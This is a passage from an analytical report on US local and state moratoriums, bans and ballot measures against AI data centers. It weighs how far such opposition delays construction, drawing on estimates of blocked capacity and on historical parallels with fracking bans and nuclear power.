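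| Miklian, October | Individual restrictions since 2017 | 603 |

Miklian counted each measure separately, so a town that replaced its moratorium with a new one can appear twice. Officials had replaced 30 of the 603 measures and rescinded six, and another 19 had expired, which leaves 548 active or extended. In his dataset, 234 measures are flagged for a further check of the source.

Miklian places the 603 measures in 445 counties, about 14 percent of all counties in the country. He counts a county if any town in it acted, and most of the 445 do not have a countywide ban. When he paired restrictions with nearby projects, a county government had adopted the restriction in only 39 of 175 pairs. Taken together, these numbers suggest that around 500 local governments had paused or banned data centers by October 2026, nearly all of them that year.

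### What a local pause or ban can do about exhaust

Most local measures are moratoriums, which give officials time to write rules. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, adopted a typical one, a 180-day halt on new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more. Two projects already seeking permits could proceed under the old rules. A moratorium like this prevents exhaust from later projects while it lasts, but it does not shut down generators that are already running.

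Early pauses may reduce construction, although the evidence is weak. By October 2026, builders had started on 18 of 110 projects (16%) in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 370 of 788 other projects (47%). Most of the gap reflects timing, because developers had announced 86 of the 110 projects only that year, so builders had had less time to start. After Miklian adjusted for announcement date and project size, the gap was about 8 percentage points, and the true difference could be zero.

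Miklian was surprised to find a much larger gap, about 20 points, where no source had recorded any opposition before the county acted. Builders had started on only one of those 39 projects. He suggests that residents often organize once a company files an application, when a pause on new applications comes too late to stop the project. Similarly, the turbines in Southaven had already arrived when residents learned of them.

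Moratoriums also have to withstand legal challenges. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year pause, then dropped it two weeks later after a developer sued for $100 million, and adopted a checklist for developers instead, according to The Texas Tribune. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) describes another case, in which a developer argued that a county must show a threat to public health, safety or welfare and that local opposition is not enough. Under that standard, evidence of air pollution could help a county more than complaints about scenery. The county would need a forecast of the harm, like the one for Pittsylvania, because an unbuilt plant has no emissions to measure.

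The permanent rules that follow a pause may matter more than the pause. Many set a minimum distance from homes, which helps with noise but does little about exhaust. A Missouri bill described in Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026) would require 500 feet, about 150 meters. At Southaven, the increase in nitrogen dioxide fell by half over about 4 km.

A permanent ban on data centers keeps their generators out of town, but it may not cover a power plant that serves a data center elsewhere, as Southaven's turbines serve Colossus 2 in Memphis. To keep out such plants, an ordinance would have to restrict them as well as data centers.

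### What voters decided

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first local data center referendum, which requires voter approval for future tax incentives above $10 million. The measure did not stop a $15 billion campus already under construction in the city for OpenAI and Oracle. Business groups had sued before the vote, and a judge let it go ahead but warned that the result might not stand, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

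Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted in June on a permanent ban on data centers. A company had already withdrawn its plan for a 49.9 MW data center there. Early results pointed to an easy win for the ban (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*), and the League of Cities lists it as enacted.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures. The table groups the results reported in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

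| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory questions against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory questions in favor | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezonings and other permissions | 6 | Defeated |
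| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Voters therefore chose the more restrictive side in 40 of 41 contests, all but Harwood. Miklian counts 42 of 42. He includes two more approved restrictions and leaves out Harwood, probably because that measure also covered other kinds of development. In his data, support for the restrictive side ranged from 60 to 88 percent. Of the 38 places he could match to the 2024 presidential vote, 29 voted Republican.

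These communities were not typical, because citizens had started more than half of the measures by petition, according to Mahoney, and that takes a good deal of local anger. But the results were lopsided and match the polls.

A voter-approved ban on large data centers also prevents the on-site power generation that would come with them. None of the other approved measures was mainly an air pollution rule. The closest was in Grove City, Ohio, where voters set community-impact standards for developments and required a public vote on any that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

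### State and federal rules

In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 MW, for up to one year. Large generators need air permits, so the pause can prevent generator exhaust as well as construction. In June the legislature had passed a broader pause that started at 20 MW, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a public policy institute. A 635 MW project proposed near Massena, New York, would have 316 diesel generators.

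Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of data center projects, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Developers who can't connect to the grid have more reason to burn gas on site, so the order could increase local pollution unless Texas also limits on-site plants.

States have also written rules for large power users, mainly to protect households from higher bills. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes customers of 75 MW or more pay the full cost of their grid connections. They must also disclose large backup generators, which the grid operator may require them to run in an emergency. That would help prevent outages elsewhere but add diesel exhaust near the data center. Virginia now makes users of 25 MW or more pay for the added capacity they need.

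The federal Ratepayer Protection Pledge goes further by encouraging companies to supply their own power. This addresses complaints about bills but can shift the burden from utility customers across a region to the people who live beside the power plant. They might well prefer a slightly higher bill, but the pledge gives them no say in that choice.

Federal policy also favors building quickly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand, along with the power plants that serve them, and to make federal land available. The order did not override local zoning on private land, so the administration has relied on persuasion there. At a White House event in 2026, Trump said that as a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big data center.

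States have more power to override a town, because towns and counties get their authority from the state. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that keeps local governments from applying zoning and noise rules to certain large data centers and the power plants built for them. Under such a law, state air permitting becomes one of the few ways neighbors can object, so disputes over redacted applications like the one in Tucker County matter more. South Dakota, by contrast, passed a law that lets local governments ban or regulate data centers.

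### Does a ban send the plant to a weaker town?

A local ban may lead developers to build somewhere with fewer rules, exposing another neighborhood instead. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* argues that this is already happening, citing a Memphis project that it says moved across the state line after pushback. For this reason, the institute, which is critical of the tech industry, wants states and Congress to step in.

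Neither Memphis nor Shelby County had banned data centers, and Colossus 1 stayed in Memphis, so the case is a poor example of a ban moving a project. Local pressure may have encouraged xAI to put its next turbines in Mississippi, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

Better evidence comes from Colleton County, South Carolina, which developers turned to after failing in a whiter, richer area. Tom's Hardware also reported that builders in Texas had begun to target rural land to avoid stricter city rules. These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often.

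Some towns act because they expect a data center proposal. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached nearby communities, though it had received no proposal itself. In Miklian's data, 256 of the 445 counties with a restriction had no data center project on record. He also found signs that restrictions spread between counties where the same opposition group works, but there were too few cases to be sure.

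As bans spread, developers will find it harder to move projects to nearby towns, but moves over longer distances could become more unequal. If organized towns copy each other's bans, the places left open will tend to lack active groups or local news, much as Saha and Mohai found for waste sites in Michigan. National data on data centers do not yet show this pattern, since planned sites are no poorer than average. But local governments adopted 534 of the 603 restrictions in Miklian's count in 2026, so many of those sites were probably chosen before the bans spread.

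A proper test would follow each developer after a refusal, record where it applied next, and compare the residents of the two places. Miklian says longer follow-up is needed to tell projects that eventually go ahead from those that companies abandon or move.

Moving a project elsewhere also spares a town some burdens more than others. A town that refuses a gas plant avoids its nitrogen dioxide if the plant goes 30 km away, but it may still get some of the nitrate particles. It can't escape higher electricity prices if its neighbors share the same grid. Prince George's County, Maryland, paused data centers in 2025, but a supporter of national rules quoted by Spotlight PA (2026) argued that its residents still pay higher rates because of data centers in Virginia.

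### Pause, oversight or uniform rules

AI Now wants a national moratorium until Congress and the states have written protections. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to pause AI data centers above 20 MW until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. A national pause would prevent developers from moving a refused project elsewhere in the United States. It would also stop data centers with clean power along with those using uncontrolled turbines, and do little about plants already running.

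Brookings researchers oppose relying on moratoriums, arguing that they will not slow the national momentum behind the buildout and that broad bans could damage the digital economy. They prefer continuing oversight, including public reporting. Reporting would have helped at Southaven, where the public did not know how many turbines were running. But the state knew a good deal about the turbines and still required no permit, so disclosure has to come with an enforced limit.

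Pauses can still help people who want oversight. David Lapp, who represents household utility customers in Maryland, told Spotlight PA that county moratoriums give the state more time to fill gaps in its rules. The two positions conflict mainly when a pause ends before officials have written any rules.

Industry groups dislike statewide pauses. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Commercial Property Executive that a pause would signal a state is "closed for business." Aton (2026) points out in *Coming to a county near you* that companies also have a reason to prefer uniform rules, since they would otherwise have to lobby hundreds of local governments. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagrees with both camps and thinks local communities are best placed to weigh the costs and benefits.

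Uniform national rules can set a minimum standard that every plant must meet, leaving towns free to ask for more, or a maximum that towns may not exceed. AI Now wants a minimum, and wants any federal law to say that it does not override stricter local rules. A minimum emission standard for on-site turbines would give developers less reason to move to towns with weaker rules, without stopping construction. It would not settle whether a neighborhood wants the plant at all.

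### Ireland's answer to a full grid

Ireland reached the limits of its grid earlier than most countries. Data centers used 22 percent of its metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, and the grid operator, EirGrid, largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether an applicant could generate its own power. Several data center operators arranged gas connections to do this.

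In December 2025 the regulator made this a general rule. A new large data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the grid capacity it requests, and must make that generation or storage available to the electricity market. It must also meet 80 percent of its annual demand with new renewable power generated in Ireland, and has six years to do so.

The rule treats on-site generation as support for the grid. An Irish plant that mostly runs when the grid is short of power would emit less over a year than one that runs around the clock, like those at Southaven. But the rule also brings generators to every large new site, and some of them will burn gas close to homes. Under European law, a site whose engines and turbines can burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more needs an industrial emissions licence. Two of the smallest trailers at Southaven would together pass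 that threshold.

Irish councils have less freedom to refuse data centers than many American councils do. In 2022 South Dublin County Council voted to keep new ones out of its development plan, and the national government ordered it to reverse the decision.

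## Whether local opposition can slow the building of AI data centers

Hundreds of American communities have banned or paused data centers, but developers have more of them under construction than ever. Whether local opposition can slow construction depends on how well projects withstand political pressure, elections and court rulings. A finished data center is fairly secure because it needs few further approvals, but a planned one still needs approval from a series of officials, some of whom will face voters before they decide.

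The case that the buildout is fragile has four premises:

1. On-site generation harms the people who live near it.
2. People who suffer harm without having a say resist.
3. Their resistance turns into delays, costs or laws.
4. Those delays, costs and laws are large enough to matter.

The conclusion that a rapid buildout will not last if it ignores local legitimacy could mean that construction will stop, or that it will continue on terms the developers did not choose. The evidence for the second reading is much stronger.

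### Harm and resistance often fall in different places

The first premise is true of only some plants. Southaven's trailer-mounted turbines harm their neighbors, but with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every one, they would do less damage than the grid power they replace, so a developer can largely avoid this harm by buying better equipment. Most data centers don't generate their own power anyway, although that is changing. *The Data Center Project Pipeline* (Dillard, Leslie and colleagues, 2026), a research note from the investment firm Bernstein, reports that only 4 percent of existing capacity uses on-site generation, compared with 22 percent of the capacity under construction and 39 percent of planned projects.

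Harm from a data center does not reliably lead to local resistance. Few of the stopped or stalled projects that Gutierrez studied were in poor or minority neighborhoods, where people may be just as angry but have fewer resources to fight. Outside groups can provide some of those resources. At Southaven, the NAACP filed a federal lawsuit, eight and a half months after the first trailer arrived.

Many people oppose data centers without having been harmed by them. Air pollution is seldom opponents' main complaint, so developers can't end the opposition just by cleaning up their turbines. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, a blog post from a company that sells cooling equipment, notes that towns have rejected plans that included noise limits and water-saving cooling. The buildout faces more resistance than the second premise predicts, but much of it comes from places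 that aren't exposed to turbine exhaust.

### How opposition delayed Project Jupiter

Southaven is a counterexample to the third premise. Despite the crowded hearing, the national press coverage and the NAACP's lawsuit, no court had ordered any turbine to stop by early December 2026, and the state had let the trailer-mounted turbines run until their removal dates.

By contrast, Project Jupiter, the New Mexico complex whose developers first split its gas plant in two, was delayed. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the delay from public filings. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts to investors and technology companies.

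In December 2025 the state's engineers calculated that one of the two turbine plants could emit up to 521 tons of NOx a year and the other up to 388. They therefore doubted that anyone could enforce the limits the developers had requested, which were just under 250 tons for each plant. By March 2026 the state had received about 7,155 public comments, and it ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July. In April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The fuel cells would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, compared with the 499 tons requested for the two turbine plants.

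The fuel cells still needed gas, but the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate pipelines, objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. In May the commission opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that the campus would start serving customers in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects it to first receive power in 2029.

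Knuhtsen and his colleagues blame the delays on a combination of the permit design, the pipeline and organized opposition. A missing historic preservation approval can badly delay a project even if nobody protests, and the developers had signed a contract that assumed the pipeline would open within a year. Knuhtsen and his colleagues think opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but adds enough months to make it miss deadlines.

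The two cases also show that opponents can resist more easily when a project must go through a public process. In New Mexico, on-site generation required an air permit and a pipeline, and each had a public process that opponents could join. In Mississippi, the state had declared the trailers exempt from permitting, so opponents had no permit to contest and had to file a lawsuit instead.

### Why the estimates of blocked capacity disagree

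The fourth premise is about scale, and the published estimates seem to contradict each other.

The most alarming figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported the group's second-quarter count of 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects the group had begun tracking in that quarter.

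These totals combine canceled projects with delayed ones, and they count delayed projects at full value. The dollar figures are also hard to convert into computing capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, while some other estimates are $10 billion. The $130 billion could therefore represent anywhere from less than 3 GW to 13 GW.

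The drop in disrupted projects in the second quarter doesn't prove that opposition weakened. Communities adopted 173 moratoriums in June alone, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). When a moratorium keeps developers from applying, the projects they would have proposed aren't counted as disrupted.

A Bernstein note in May classed 32 GW of planned North American data center capacity as "stranded." *数据中心项目管道* (Dillard, 2026), a Chinese summary of the note, puts the figure a year earlier at 0.9 GW and credits the underlying data to a firm called Aterio. Bernstein blamed local opposition for the increase. The stranded total had reached 38 GW by June, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026), which cautions that Bernstein does not separate projects that communities blocked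 from those that moved elsewhere.

The 32 GW is 11 percent of a 295 GW pipeline that would take ten years to build at the current rate, so developers have planned far more than they can build soon. In the year to April 2026, stranded capacity rose by about 31 GW, and capacity under construction rose by about 37 GW, from 21 to 59 GW.

Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reported in February that Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers planned for 2026 to open late because of scarce power, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition. Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April for a story about electrical equipment, and other outlets then turned this forecast into a claim that half of the projects had been canceled. *We've seen the data center hysterics before*, an opinion column in the Washington Examiner, stated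 as fact that half had been "delayed or canceled" and warned that moratoriums would make the delays permanent. Confirmed cancellations are much rarer. According to MSCI's *Can US Utilities Meet AI's Need for Speed?*, Heatmap News counted at least 25 in 2025, up from two in 2023.

The most reassuring estimate also comes from SemiAnalysis, in an October 17 post reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Maya Barkin, an analyst at the firm, checked each project in an area with a moratorium and judged that about 2.3 of 21 GW would probably be late. That is 6 percent of the 38 GW the firm expects to open in 2027. Barkin's September estimate was 1.5 of about 20 GW. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the other projects were protected from the new rules or would not need the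 affected approval until after the pause ended.

| Source and date | What it counts | Held up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, first quarter of 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed by local opposition | at least 75 projects, $130 billion | – |
| Data Center Watch, second quarter of 2026 | The same | 45 projects, $68 billion | over half of newly tracked large projects |
| Bernstein, April 2026 | Planned capacity that has stalled | 32 GW | 295 GW planned, 59 GW under construction |
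| Sightline, February 2026 | Projects due in 2026 that will be late for any reason | 30–50% | 140 projects, 16 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, October 2026 | Capacity that local moratoriums will probably delay | 2.3 GW | 38 GW due in 2027 |

All of these figures could be right at once. Suppose a company needs one 1 GW data center and, expecting opposition, announces one in each of four counties. Two counties refuse, a third adopts a one-year pause, and the fourth approves the project, which opens on time. Counting announced projects gives 3 of 4 GW blocked or delayed, while counting only the capacity the company needed gives no delay.

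Real developers hold land in several places, and many announced projects are even less firm. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of large connections, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of that "phantom" demand.

The SemiAnalysis method is better for predicting how much computing power will open in the next year or so. Its forecast for large cloud companies' own sites at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent over six months of growing opposition. But the 2.3 GW figure covers only moratoriums. It leaves out Texas, projects that lost a rezoning vote, and sites that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

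### The Texas freeze and the 2028 pipeline

In Texas, the country's largest data center market, Governor Greg Abbott's audit was already delaying grid connections when the state froze data center permits at its environmental agency on September 21, 2026. The freeze also stopped new on-site power plants. Oregon paused its air and water permits for data centers from October until July 2027.

Barkin and her colleagues consider a long Texas freeze the biggest risk to their forecast. They are confident about 2027 because roughly three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states is already under construction. They expect the country to add another 62 GW in 2028, but construction hasn't started on most of it.

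Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of the 2028 total, or about 18 GW. The freeze will have lasted about eight months if it continues until the legislature's regular session ends on May 31, 2027. If every Texas project slipped by eight months and openings were spread evenly over the year, about 12 GW, or a fifth of the national total, would move from 2028 into 2029. This is an upper limit, because some projects already have their permits and others could wait without opening late.

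The November elections made a long freeze more likely. Democrats won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or rein in data centers, according to *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature gave communities a voice, protected household bills and ended tax breaks for data centers. Abbott remains governor until January and could lift the freeze before then. The grid operator planned to file its audit report on December 10, but filing it does not by itself restart permitting.

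The change spans both parties. Of the 20 candidates for governor whose positions Barkin and her colleagues compared, nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted stricter conditions, and each party was about evenly split. In Ohio and Oregon, both candidates favored a pause. State action of this kind is the best evidence for the fourth premise, because a large state, unlike a county, can delay enough projects to change the national total.

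### How opposition raises costs without blocking anything

Opposition can also delay a project or raise its cost without stopping it. Cleaner turbines are probably the cheapest concession a developer can make. The benefits and costs that Qiang and colleagues calculated imply that SCR on all the Southaven trailers that lack it would cost very roughly $350 million over 30 years in today's money. Cleanview estimates that a 1 GW data center earns that much in under two weeks, so the expense alone can't explain why a developer would refuse, though a shortage of suitable equipment might.

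Delay costs a developer far more than the pollution controls opponents want. At the same rate, the developer of a 1 GW site loses $800 million to $1 billion in revenue for each month of delay. Opponents who can add six months of hearings therefore have much more bargaining power than the price of the controls would suggest, and a developer who expects a challenge has good reason to offer selective catalytic reduction (SCR) at the start.

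Delay also worries lenders and tenants. Developers often borrow to build and repay the loan from rent, which starts only when the site opens. Davis and Olson report that Oracle acted to protect itself from steep costs tied to the delays at Project Jupiter, which they value at $165 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Capital alone no longer clears a site*, reports that Morgan Stanley warned more broadly that money is no longer enough to secure a location. If lenders start charging more for sites with unsettled permits, even towns that never adopt a ban could affect where developers build.

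The most lasting effect may come from laws written during a pause. SemiAnalysis argued in posts collected by PulseAugur that laws outlast moratoriums, and that a one-year pause gives governments time to write the rules they want. Barkin and her colleagues worry less about conditions than about pauses, because a developer can meet a condition and keep building. Some conditions are already spreading. Developers have begun offering credits on household electricity bills, and Amazon Web Services and Google have begun moving away from nondisclosure agreements like the ones utility officials signed in Memphis. Moving away from those agreements increases openness, but neither change reduces exhaust.

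Khanna expects the buildout to continue, but "more slowly and expensively." That fits the evidence better than a collapse or no change, though the slowdown was still mostly a forecast in late 2026.

### What protects the buildout

Developers' main defense against local opposition is to move. According to Knuhtsen and his colleagues, companies increasingly withdraw a proposal before a vote, so that other counties have no public rejection to cite, and then apply somewhere friendlier. Iceotope similarly says the industry's money "relocates" when a town refuses. A new site can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so moving works best for companies that already hold land elsewhere. It also depends on some large state staying open to data centers, and Texas had been the usual choice.

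Companies can also expand their existing campuses. Debate Arguments' *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters, points out that this would make a ban on new sites easy to evade. The national moratorium bill therefore covers expansions too.

Federal support has not overridden local zoning. President Trump's July 2025 order promotes building on old industrial land and Superfund sites, which spares farmland and may avoid some local fights. But contaminated land is often beside neighborhoods that already have a lot of industry, so the policy could send more turbines to the people who have lived with pollution the longest. Federal support could also end with the next administration.

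In the Southaven lawsuit, the government argued that the military needs the computing power. That argument might protect a few sites that do classified work, but it would be hard to extend to data centers that mostly serve commercial customers.

Local opposition is least able to slow data centers that are already open or nearly so. *AI data centers updates*, a log kept by the research group Epoch AI, shows the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, growing from 421 to 618 MW in October 2026, during the state's permit freeze. It also shows Lake Mariner, a campus in western New York that Anthropic uses, growing from 42 to 210 MW that month, three months after New York paused permits for large data centers. In August, Musk said that SpaceX, the company in the best-known local dispute, still aimed to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027.

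### Denton's fracking ban

Denton, Texas, is the standard example of a local ban that failed. The city had more than 200 gas wells within its limits. In November 2014, about 59 percent of voters approved a ban on hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which breaks up underground rock to release gas. An industry group and the state's land office sued the next day.

The legislature then passed House Bill 40, which Governor Abbott signed in May 2015. It gave the state sole authority over oil and gas operations and left cities only limited powers over surface matters such as noise and traffic. A company resumed fracking in Denton within weeks, and the city council repealed the ban in June, about six months after it took effect.

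In New York, by contrast, several towns used zoning to ban fracking, and the state's highest court upheld their right to do so in 2014. After years without issuing permits, the state announced its own ban that December and later wrote it into law. Harsanyi (2026), a critic of both policies, notes in *Luddites Are Winning the Data Center Debate* that New York's fracking ban also began as a moratorium.

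In both states, the local bans lasted only as long as the state allowed. Denton also faced the most powerful industry in Texas, which paid royalties to many landowners and taxes to the state. West Virginia has already overridden its towns' data center rules, much as Texas overrode Denton's ban. But Abbott, who signed the Texas bill, froze data center permits eleven years later. Around 500 local governments had acted against data centers by late 2026, and they are much harder for a governor to overrule than the one city that challenged the gas industry in 2014.

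### How nuclear power stalled

The history of US nuclear power is more encouraging for opponents of data centers. Utilities ordered about 250 reactors from the 1950s through 1978, then none for about thirty years. They canceled nearly half of those reactors, including every one ordered after 1973.

Opposition was only part of the cause. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants. High interest rates then made long construction projects very expensive. Reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. Orders had already collapsed by the mid-1970s, before the largest protests and before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

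But opposition made the financial problems worse. A 1971 court ruling forced regulators to take environmental reviews seriously, opponents contested licenses, and new safety rules after Three Mile Island required companies to rebuild parts of unfinished plants. Each extra year added interest, and by 1982 a delay that a utility could have afforded in 1968 could ruin it.

Local opposition can help close even a finished plant, as it did at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area and refused to take part in an emergency plan, which the plant needed for a full license. The utility completed the plant anyway, at a cost of nearly $6 billion, but ran only low-power tests. In 1989 the utility agreed with the state to close the plant, and customers paid for it for decades. Most other completed reactors kept running, and nuclear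 plants still supply nearly a fifth of US electricity.

Data centers are in a stronger position for now than nuclear plants were. They take a year or two to build once work starts, instead of ten or more, so the rules have less time to change during construction. Demand for computing is also growing, while demand for electricity had slowed. Davis and Olson report that developers have signed $1 trillion in leases for the capacity due in 2027. Data centers could follow the nuclear pattern if AI revenue disappointed investors or borrowing became much more expensive. Local delays that developers can now absorb might then end projects, mostly those that haven't broken ground.

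### Opposition as a way to slow AI

Some people want to stop data centers because of the AI developed in them. When Senator Bernie Sanders first called for a national moratorium, in December 2025, he said that data centers were powering an "unregulated sprint" to develop AI. He argued that a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up." Ordinary voters have little influence over an AI company's research but a good deal over the local boards that approve its data centers. A pause could also give the companies a reason to accept national rules, since Congress could end the pause by passing those rules.

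The usual view is that local bans move data centers without slowing AI, and the figures for 2027 mostly support it. Moratoriums will probably delay 2.3 GW, which is about three weeks of construction at a rate of 38 GW a year. Even an eight-month freeze in Texas would delay at most 12 GW, or about ten weeks of national construction at the pace forecast for 2028. A company short of capacity could also give its next model priority over cheaper services, so the delay to the most advanced AI might be shorter still.

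The reply that companies can build elsewhere is weaker against state and national action, because each large state that closes leaves fewer places to go. A national moratorium would leave only sites abroad, where companies would face export rules for chips and sometimes local protests. Khanna mentions opposition in Chile, India, Japan and Malaysia, and protests in 15 European countries in November. But a national moratorium would require an act of Congress, and local opposition would matter mainly by building support for one. People who want to halt advanced AI altogether often seek international action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, argue for an international treaty.

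People who want to slow AI also have different goals from people who live near a data center's turbines. A data center that met most of the neighbors' demands in Memphis and Southaven would train models just as fast, but a campaign to slow AI needs the project to fail. If the developer moves the project to a town with weaker rules, residents there will breathe the exhaust instead.
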